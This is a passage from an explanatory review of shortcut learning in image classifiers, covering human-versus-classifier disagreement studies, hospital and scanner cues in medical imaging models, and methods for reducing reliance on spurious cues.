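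They chose four classifiers with high robust accuracy, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The search for each picture worked as follows:

1. Pick two classifiers and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other.
2. Generate 22 candidate pictures. Each comes from 130 numbers, of which 128 control the picture's details and two control the mix of the target classes.
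3. Score each candidate by the loss −ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B), where p₁(A) is the first classifier's probability for its target and p₂(B) is the second's.
4. Move the search towards the numbers that gave low losses, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The loss is low only if both classifiers are confident in their targets. It is 0.21 if each gives its target a probability of 90%, but 2.31 if one gives 99% and the other 10%. The search needs only the classifiers' outputs, so it would work even on a network whose gradients are misleading or unavailable.

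The team used four animal classes (lion, golden retriever, indigo bird and tailed frog) and four vehicle classes (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). These eight classes make 56 ordered pairs, and the four classifiers make six pairs. After 2,688 searches and a few extra ones, the team kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of class pair and classifier pair, or 6 · 56 · 3 = 1,008 pictures. They scored each picture by the lower of its two target probabilities.

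Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, and ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two target classes without a time limit and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each classifier matched a person's choice on the pictures built to make it disagree with another classifier. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Match with people (%) |
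|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 49.3 |

A person's choice matched the majority judgement of the other nine people who saw the picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous. When all ten people agreed, the classifiers still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

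A finer measure, which also used the strength of each preference, showed a weak match for the two convolutional networks. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15. The transformers' scores were not reliably above zero.

### Did the search guarantee the result?

The team built the pictures so that the two classifiers would disagree, and part of the result follows from that design. People had two options and the classifiers always favoured different ones, so every answer matched exactly one classifier. The four percentages in the table therefore had to average about 50%, whatever people answered.

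However, no single classifier was bound to score 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences followed one of the four classifiers, with about as much disagreement between individuals as in the real data. That classifier matched the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on pictures designed to distinguish it from the others. If any of the four had sorted these pictures as people do, it would have scored well above 50%.

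The simulation shows that each classifier has failures of this kind, but not how common they are. If all four classifiers were equally close to people and disagreed only on rare pictures, the search would find those pictures and the average would still be 50%. The average therefore does not mean that each classifier is right only half the time on ordinary photographs.

Classifiers that played no part in the search give a fairer estimate of the wider gap between robust models and people. Each of the original four matched people's judgments 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures built to make the others disagree. The team also tested another 17 robust models from RobustBench, leaving out close relatives of the original four. These matched people 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people who judged the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time, 14 points above that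 average.

Much of the failure in the first test was therefore specific to the classifier under attack, but a substantial gap remained without it. These pictures may still have been unusually hard for the 17 models, because they were built to make four classifiers disagree and the 17 models were trained in similar ways to those four. The models' 67.3% agreement with people is therefore probably lower than it would be on ordinary photographs.

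Among the 17 models, higher robust accuracy did not predict better agreement with people, and neither did model size or accuracy on unaltered pictures. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With so few models, a correlation much weaker than 0.5 would usually go undetected, so a modest benefit is still possible. But Feather and colleagues also found no reliable link, using a different measure and more networks.

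### Why both sets of results can be right

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training pictures. The generated pictures can lie far outside that distance, where the training objective does not specify the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever". A robust network can therefore be sensitive to many of the same small changes to a photograph as people are, and still draw the boundary between classes in a different place than people do.

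The studies also used different kinds of robust network. The image changes that steered people so well in 2023 came from ℓ2-trained networks, and those from ℓ∞-trained networks worked much less well. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks developed for one ℓ∞ budget, so ℓ2 networks might do better on their pictures. Because they didn't test ordinary networks, their results show that adversarial training did not make the classifiers match people, but not whether it brought them closer or moved them further away.

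The experiment also did not identify the cues behind the disagreements. A classifier that labels an image "garbage truck" where people see a container ship may be using the background, a texture or a pattern that people cannot see, or it may be using the same visible shapes as people but weighting them differently. Some disagreements could come from faint traces of the generator, which were absent from the classifiers' training photographs. Robust classifiers that relied on hidden cues would be expected to disagree with people in this way, but so would classifiers that only used visible cues differently.

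## Where have hidden shortcuts affected systems meant for real use?

Medical researchers can sometimes find out which cue a classifier uses, because hospitals record when and where each scan was taken and on which machine. Most of their studies report AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

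### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The team trained convolutional networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives each model's AUC on X-rays not used in training.

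| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did no better than the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. Much of its advantage on the pooled test therefore probably came from identifying each X-ray's hospital. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, scored 0.861 because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH.

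The combined network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but that was the highest score of the three networks there, although the estimate is rough because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The misleading figure is the 0.931, which a developer with no outside data would have reported.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One visible clue was the small metal token technicians place in the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side, because the hospitals used different tokens. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When the team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This may overstate how widely the cue was spread, since a region's score also reflects its surroundings.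 Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in how hospitals capture, process or compress X-rays could be responsible.

A network also separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The researchers looked through the images only afterwards, and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency X-rays had black and white reversed. Like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, this cue was visible, but nobody had noticed it.

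None of this proves that the pneumonia network used which hospital a patient came from. To test that, the team selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, keeping the overall rate at 5%. The hospital-only column shows the calculated score for a model whose only input was each patient's hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | Hospital alone | Pooled test | Indiana |
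|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on the pooled test and worse on the Indiana data when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. However, they were research models for a simulated screening task, and no hospital was using them.

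### COVID-19 X-rays from another collection

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients, so many combined a new collection of positive cases with an older collection of negative ones. Any difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation with 408 COVID-positive X-rays from a public collection, which its organisers had assembled from scientific articles and websites, and negatives from the NIH X-rays. The resulting networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same collections but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse elsewhere, even though their positive and negative cases came from the same region.

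The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap also remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, so the presence of infected patients with normal-looking lungs does not fully explain it.

Heatmaps highlighted the side markers, the edges of the pictures and the patients' shoulders. Heatmaps can mislead, so the direct tests are stronger evidence. In one pair of X-rays, the team swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative patient. The negative patient's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive patient's fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection,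 multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

These tests show that the networks used the cues, rather than merely being able to detect them. The networks had probably also learned some real signs of disease, because when the team trained a generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, it changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders. Anyone who looks for the markers can see them, but a radiologist might see a slight difference in position without suspecting that it mattered.

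DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks in the same way as models that had recently been proposed as potential tools, although the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, said that the study had examined those models. The results cast serious doubt on the published models but do not measure how any of them performed in a clinic.

An encoder can pass such a shortcut on to the systems built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, an encoder pretrained on medical pictures. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. Separating the results by source revealed a problem that the overall accuracy did not show. The classifier was correct on every NIH X-ray but wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients in the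 more varied public collection. In the team's examples, the encoder treated two positive X-rays as similar mainly because both had text on them.

### Why a second hospital may not reveal the shortcut

External validation means testing a model on data from a hospital that supplied no training data. It exposes a shortcut only if the link between cue and disease is different there.

Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Suppose that at two hospitals, 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung also show a tube. A model that detects only tubes will find 80% of the cases at both hospitals, so the external test will seem to confirm that it works. But it will miss every patient who arrives at the emergency department without a tube, and these patients most need a diagnosis. Testing the model at a third hospital with the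 same practice would not reveal the problem.

Many cues could persist this way because medical practice is similar from place to place. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so a portable scan may be a cue for pneumonia almost everywhere. In dermatology, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* lists surgical skin markings among the known shortcuts, and many clinics may mark suspicious moles before removing them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both the original and new hospitals. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both of their datasets. They conclude that shared shortcuts probably account for some of the performance that remained in the external test, and real signs of COVID-19 for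 only a minority of the original performance. Their evidence for that share is indirect, since a network that can identify sex need not use it to diagnose COVID-19.

A drop at a second hospital does not prove a shortcut either. The patients there may be less ill, or the radiologists may apply the label more strictly. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, counted an X-ray as positive even when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

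Covering parts of an image can help reveal shortcuts, but not always. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports strong evidence of shortcuts from masking chest X-rays, but comparing scores in the same way showed no sign of one in a glaucoma classifier. A heatmap of an eye photograph could also highlight the right region while the network used the wrong feature within it.

### Race in scans where experts cannot see it

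Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest example of a cue that people cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, they trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally thought impossible. The networks reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray networks still scored above 0.9 on images from other hospitals.

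The team tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density combined with age reached 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and body build scored at most 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, barely affected the networks' performance. Disease may play a larger role, since the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Balancing the data may also have left fewer training images, which could explain part of the drop.

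The cue was spread across the X-ray and survived noise and blur. Networks usually scored almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole picture. The AUC was still 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy pictures and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. Networks also did well when trained on pictures filtered to keep only fine detail, although the team's radiologists could not tell that these were X-rays.

But these networks were trained to predict race, so the study shows that the information is available, not that diagnostic models use it. Gichoya and colleagues say they established no new differences in performance between racial groups. They still conclude, based on earlier studies that had found such differences, that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a model can do worse for one group without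 identifying the group, for example if its training labels were less accurate for those patients.

Race is not equally easy to predict from every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. The experiments suggested that these networks inferred race from characteristics that differ between groups of patients. The type of scan may explain why these results differ from those for chest X-rays, but the difference is also a reason not to treat the chest X-ray figures as typical.

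### Beans, beer and the year of the X-ray

If a label has no plausible visual sign, a model that predicts it must be using something else. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling applied this idea by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. Dartmouth Health's announcement of the 2024 study, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, reports that the networks reached "surprising levels of accuracy".

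According to NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024), the networks used patients' race and gender, the city where the X-ray was taken and the scanner model. These are useful clues to diet, which differs between places and groups of people. Networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers had little success removing such influences because the networks learned other patterns instead.

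The study matters for research that uses AI to look for new signs of disease, even though predicting beer or bean consumption from knee X-rays would not make a useful product. If a network predicted a real illness from the same X-rays, the result would seem far more believable, and scientists might think the information came from the bone when it came from the scanner. Diet could conceivably affect the knee indirectly, for instance through body weight, but the prediction would still not be evidence of a specific effect of eating beans.

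### Two scanners of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals could avoid the problem by buying identical equipment. They used photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and detects the sound waves the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The technique can show blood and oxygen levels without surgery.

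The team examined four devices of one commercial model. Each left its own marks in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors or ring-shaped noise. The team then used calf scans from two of the devices, covering 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries. After the team corrected the images for the known faults, a network could still tell the two devices apart perfectly. Given only a 3 × 3 millimetre square at a single wavelength, it had an AUC of 0.74.

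To test whether diagnostic networks used these marks, the team varied the link between device and disease in the training data. They measured it with the phi coefficient:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of ill and healthy people scanned with the first device, and *c* and *d* are the same for the second. If the first device scanned 75 ill and 25 healthy people and the second scanned 25 ill and 75 healthy people, φ is (5,625 − 625) / 10,000 = 0.5. If device and illness are not linked, φ is 0. The sign only shows which device scanned more of the ill people.

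Networks trained without a link between device and diagnosis worked about equally well on both devices. With a link of strength 0.5, a network tended to classify people as ill on one device and healthy on the other, and its AUC fell sharply on test data with the opposite link. Bias was already evident at 0.25, where, for groups of equal size, about 62% of the people on one device were ill and 38% on the other. At full strength, the device alone determined the diagnosis. The early COVID-19 collections had a link of that strength between source and disease, and *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites another real case, in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly.

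This experiment separates unusually well the information a network detects from the information it uses for diagnosis. Even in networks trained with no link between device and disease, the early layers carried a lot of information about the device, but it did not noticeably affect the diagnosis. The disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, which made the networks more likely to use the easily recognised device as a shortcut. The main limitation is that the two devices were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might differ less. However, even a single machine can change over time as its sensors wear out, so a study that scans all its healthy volunteers before its patients could create the same shortcut. The devices were commercial products, but the diagnostic networks were research models.

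### Better pictures, more missed defects

The same kind of failure can occur in factories. Kauffmann and colleagues used MVTec-AD, a public collection of product photographs, to study a simple program for finding manufacturing defects. The program compares each new picture with pictures of flawless products and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. It seemed to work very well on five types of product, including bottles and pills, missing only 4% of the defects.

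The team then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version, which smooths jagged edges. The program now missed 26% of the defects. It had relied partly on very fine detail, much of it in the background, and the new software removed that detail. This made the differences smaller, so more defective products fell below the threshold. Resetting the threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but only if someone had noticed the problem. A more advanced detector also became less accurate.

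Although this change was simulated on a public dataset, it is realistic because engineers may update image-processing software without thinking of it as a change to the inspection system.

### Who controls the picture?

If a routine update can change a model's decisions by accident, someone could also change them on purpose. Equipment suppliers, software maintainers and the staff who choose file settings all influence how pictures are captured or processed. If a model relies on a trace that they control, they may be able to shift its decisions while the pictures still look normal.

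Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a change to how images are resized or captured can apply the same ordinary setting to every picture. Choosing that setting might require only knowing which setting accompanies which label, without access to the model's internals. The change can also exceed a small perturbation budget.

Someone who supplies training data could also create a shortcut by processing most pictures of one class differently, as Stojnić and colleagues did openly with JPEG compression.

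The threat has limits. The effect may be small, as it was for compression in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and an intruder who can alter a hospital's scans could probably do more direct harm. The evidence also comes from experiments, such as those with swapped markers on X-rays or compressed pictures that fooled detectors of AI-generated images, rather than from deliberate attacks on systems in use.

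The medical studies mostly tested research models on stored scans, and none linked an injury to a hidden shortcut. This is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong diagnosis caused by traces the scanner left in the image would look like any other mistake.

A trial of Google's mammography system comes closer to real use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that, on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with only slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold for raising an alarm.

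The trial shows that a system can pass a large test on stored scans and still need adjustment for current ones. That need does not prove that the system used a shortcut. If new equipment raised every score by 0.05, for instance, more women would cross a fixed threshold even though the system still ranked them as well as before.

### What official rules and researchers ask for

Gichoya and colleagues wrote in 2022 that regulation had not yet produced strong processes for detecting that a model can recognise race, or for limiting the resulting harm. The review *Shortcuts causing bias in radiology artificial intelligence* points to legal changes that will penalise the use of biased models. Such rules give developers a reason to compare results between groups of patients, but these comparisons may not catch every shortcut. For example, a model that relied on the scanner could be equally accurate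 for men and women and for every racial group.

Researchers ask for more specific checks. Zech and colleagues want developers to test models on new patients at a variety of hospitals and to measure how the models affect diagnosis in practice. Gichoya and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by race, sex and age, which requires datasets to record them. DeGrave and colleagues call for routine reporting of where scans came from and how they were processed, and argue that explanation methods should be applied to a model before hospitals use it. Of the methods they used themselves, swapping markers between images is a better example to follow than heatmaps.

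Bender and colleagues also propose requiring developers to report how a model performs when the link between device and disease is stronger, weaker or reversed. This would have exposed several of these failures. Developers can often run the test by choosing different subsets of their existing scans, as long as they have scans of both ill and healthy people from each device. The test was impossible with the early COVID-19 collections that took all their positive cases from one source and all their negative cases from another.

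## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and how far?

If a classifier diagnoses pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital, the ideal fix is to collect new X-rays in which hospital and disease are unrelated. This is often too slow or expensive, so researchers have developed methods that correct a classifier using existing data. These methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the shortcut.

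### When every picture has a label for the cue

Suppose the developer knows, for each training picture, both its class and whether the cue is present. Two classes then give four groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

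min over θ of max over g of E_g[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E_g is the average over the pictures in group g. Suppose a shortcut rule has a loss of 0.1 on the 98% of pictures where the cue matches the label and 2.0 on the rest, while a rule based on the core feature has a loss of 0.3 in every group. Ordinary training prefers the shortcut, because its average loss is only 0.138. Group DRO prefers the core feature, because 0.3 is lower than 2.0.

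In practice, training works as follows:

1. Compute the average loss of each group.
2. Increase the weight of groups with a high loss.
3. Adjust the network to lower the weighted sum of the losses.
4. Repeat, with a strong penalty on large internal weights, and stop early.

The precautions in the last step matter because a large network can memorise a few exceptions. Its training loss then falls in every group, but it still uses the shortcut on new pictures.

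Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes less compute than retraining the whole network because it retrains only the last layer, on a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. It works if the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

Two other methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use the labels to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC moves every picture to the same position along this direction, so that later layers cannot use it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its response to the cue:

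total loss = L + λ · (∇f · v)²,

where v is the direction, ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with the internal numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### When someone can mark the cue's location

The method Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalises influence from regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. For the horse tag, it would work like this:

1. Draw a box around the tag in each training picture.
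2. During training, compute a gradient map of each picture.
3. Add up the squared gradients inside the box and add a multiple of this sum to the loss.
4. Adjust the network to lower the total.

The network can reduce the penalty by responding less to the tag. However, this approach works only if the cue has a definite location. JPEG compression affects the whole picture, so nobody could mark it without also marking the horse. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) add that attribution methods can miss a network's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

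### When there are no labels or marks

Just Train Twice (JTT) infers the groups from a classifier's mistakes. It trains a weaker classifier, then a second one with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. A classifier that relies on a cue tends to fail where the cue misleads, so its errors can stand in for the rare groups. Those errors may also include pictures that are mislabelled or difficult to classify.

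Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that group labels also fail to capture subtle cues, such as reliance on particular pixels. Their method looks for internal features shared by pictures from different classes that the classifier puts in the same class. It then retrains the last layer so that those features alone no longer lead to the right answer. Nobody has to name the features, but the method needs held-back pictures on which those features mislead the classifier.

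Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the method that Bender, Delzer and colleagues developed further, creates the missing exceptions:

1. For each training picture, a generator makes a realistic edit that changes the classifier's answer, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the person in the edited picture is really smiling.
3. If so, the classifier responded to the right feature, and the method discards the edit.
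4. If not, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.
5. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

If the classifier relies on a watermark, some edits will change only the watermark. Labelling these edited images "not smiling" provides the counterexamples that the original data lacked.

### Eight counterexamples per group

Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five of these methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five datasets:

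- Squares contains small squares on plain backgrounds. The class is the brightness of the square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling contains CelebA faces with a watermark whose opacity is the cue.
- Blond also uses CelebA. The class is hair colour and the cue is the person's sex.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue slides with and without cancer. The cue is the difference in colour between two hospitals.
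- Follicles contains microscope pictures of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The stage depends on the layers of cells, but follicle size, the cue, correlates naturally with it.

For each of the first four, the researchers used 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures to choose settings. In one version, the cue matched the class 98% of the time, so each of the two rare groups had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Another version had only one rare group. Every method started from the same ordinarily trained ResNet-18. On Squares, this network scored 97.5% on the validation pictures but 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size.

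The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, in per cent. The first four methods received the true cue labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond, two rare groups | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
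| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions, but it did not eliminate the shortcuts. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.3% on Squares with two rare groups but about 52% or lower in four versions. On Camelyon17 with one rare group, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not explain why.

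The comparison is also somewhat uneven. DFR usually had only 32 pictures to learn from, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, leaving little to correct. On Follicles, with 93 pictures per group, DFR gained ten points. CFKD used no cue labels, but its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data that the other methods did not use. That teacher evaluated four edits per picture, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000, which would be a lot of work for a pathologist.

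This is also not an independent confirmation of CFKD. Bender led the 2025 study too, and the two papers report identical CFKD scores for Follicles and the four versions with two rare groups. The papers' DFR scores on Camelyon17 differ by almost nine points (63.2% and 71.9%), so the results seem to depend heavily on details of the set-up.

The researchers also tried to label the cues automatically by clustering heatmaps, the technique that had revealed the padded margins in aeroplane pictures. This worked well on Squares. On Smiling, only 20% of the 30 pictures it assigned to one rare group belonged there, and on Blond it produced no usable labels. In Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared only on healthy slides, and in Blond it often grouped people by background colour. Clustering failed to label the intended cue in these cases, but the results suggest that it can reveal cues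 nobody had planned.

Settings were also hard to choose with so few validation images. When a rare group has only two, one changed prediction moves the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. On Blond with one rare group, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but best on the test images when applied after the sixth. A developer with so few counterexamples may gain more from collecting another hundred than from switching methods.

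### Do the generated pictures do the work?

Extra pictures alone do not explain CFKD's gains. When Bender, Delzer and colleagues added pictures from the same generator without a teacher, the score on Squares rose only from 51.1% to 54.9%, and the score on Camelyon17 did not change. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier fell to chance. A human teacher improved the classifier, but this was tested on Squares, where anyone can judge the answer.

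The quality of the edits matters just as much. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with its usual editing technique, but accuracy stayed the same or fell with three alternative techniques. CFKD can work even when the training data contain no counterexamples, while the other methods in the comparison cannot run without them.

### Larger training steps

A developer can also change the training procedure without adding any information, for example by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network's internal numbers. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that a large learning rate can reduce reliance on shortcuts considerably.

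They trace the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network follows the cue, and large training steps quickly make its answers more confident. Suppose the cue misleads in 2.5% of pictures and the network favours its chosen class by a score margin *k*. The loss is ln(1 + e^*k*) on each wrong answer and ln(1 + e^(−*k*)) on each right one. The misleading pictures contribute about 10% of the total loss when *k* = 1 and 95% when *k* = 5. At the larger margin, the network learns mainly from those pictures, much as if someone had labelled them and given them more weight.

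The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tested. The first four rows use test sets in which the cue carries no information about the label.

| Pictures | Network | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Dim digit beside a misleading bright one | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
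| Photograph with a misleading digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| CelebA faces, worst group | Transformer | 40.9 | 48.2 |

Some of these gains are very large for a change that needs no labels, though the gain on real faces is modest. Adjusting the batch size, the momentum or the loss function also helped, bringing ResNet-18 to between 90% and 92% on coloured digits. The method depends on exceptions in the training data, since without them there are no confident mistakes to learn from. A developer whose validation pictures contain the same shortcut may not be able to tell which learning rate is best.

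Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large learning rates also work well on ordinary photographs because they suppress hidden shortcuts. They report that attribution maps put less weight on backgrounds at large learning rates. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because such maps are often misleading.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most of these experiments involve one intended cue, but real pictures contain many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to test what happens with two. Each picture shows a city or country car, a background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, and both fail to match it in only 0.25% of pictures.

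Li and colleagues found that many methods, including methods designed to combat shortcuts, reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on another.

They also found a previously unnoticed shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of carton factories, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. When the team added a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average drop in overall accuracy across all the models tested was 10.7 points. A CLIP model that had never trained on ImageNet lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. Its web training data probably contained such watermarks too.

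The carton shortcut probably does not explain all of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. The average probability the model gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so the watermark may also have obscured objects or shifted predictions toward other classes.

A ResNet-50 trained on pictures in the style of paintings, which reduces reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons instead of 40. That difference is only six pictures, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so it is weak evidence of the same trade-off. The network's overall loss from the watermark was smaller, at 17.3 points.

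In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each cue's strength is its log odds of being right, which is added to the evidence for the right class when the cue agrees with the label and subtracted when it misleads. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, giving it a strength of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and two shortcuts are each right 95% of the time, giving each a strength of 2.9. The table shows the total evidence when the core feature is right. The classifier is correct if the total is positive.

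| Picture | Both shortcuts in use | Object shortcut removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Both mislead | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Removing the object shortcut makes the classifier fail when only the background misleads, because the object no longer offsets the background's effect. The worst case still improves from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm some groups. Deep networks in Alavi's experiments showed the same pattern.

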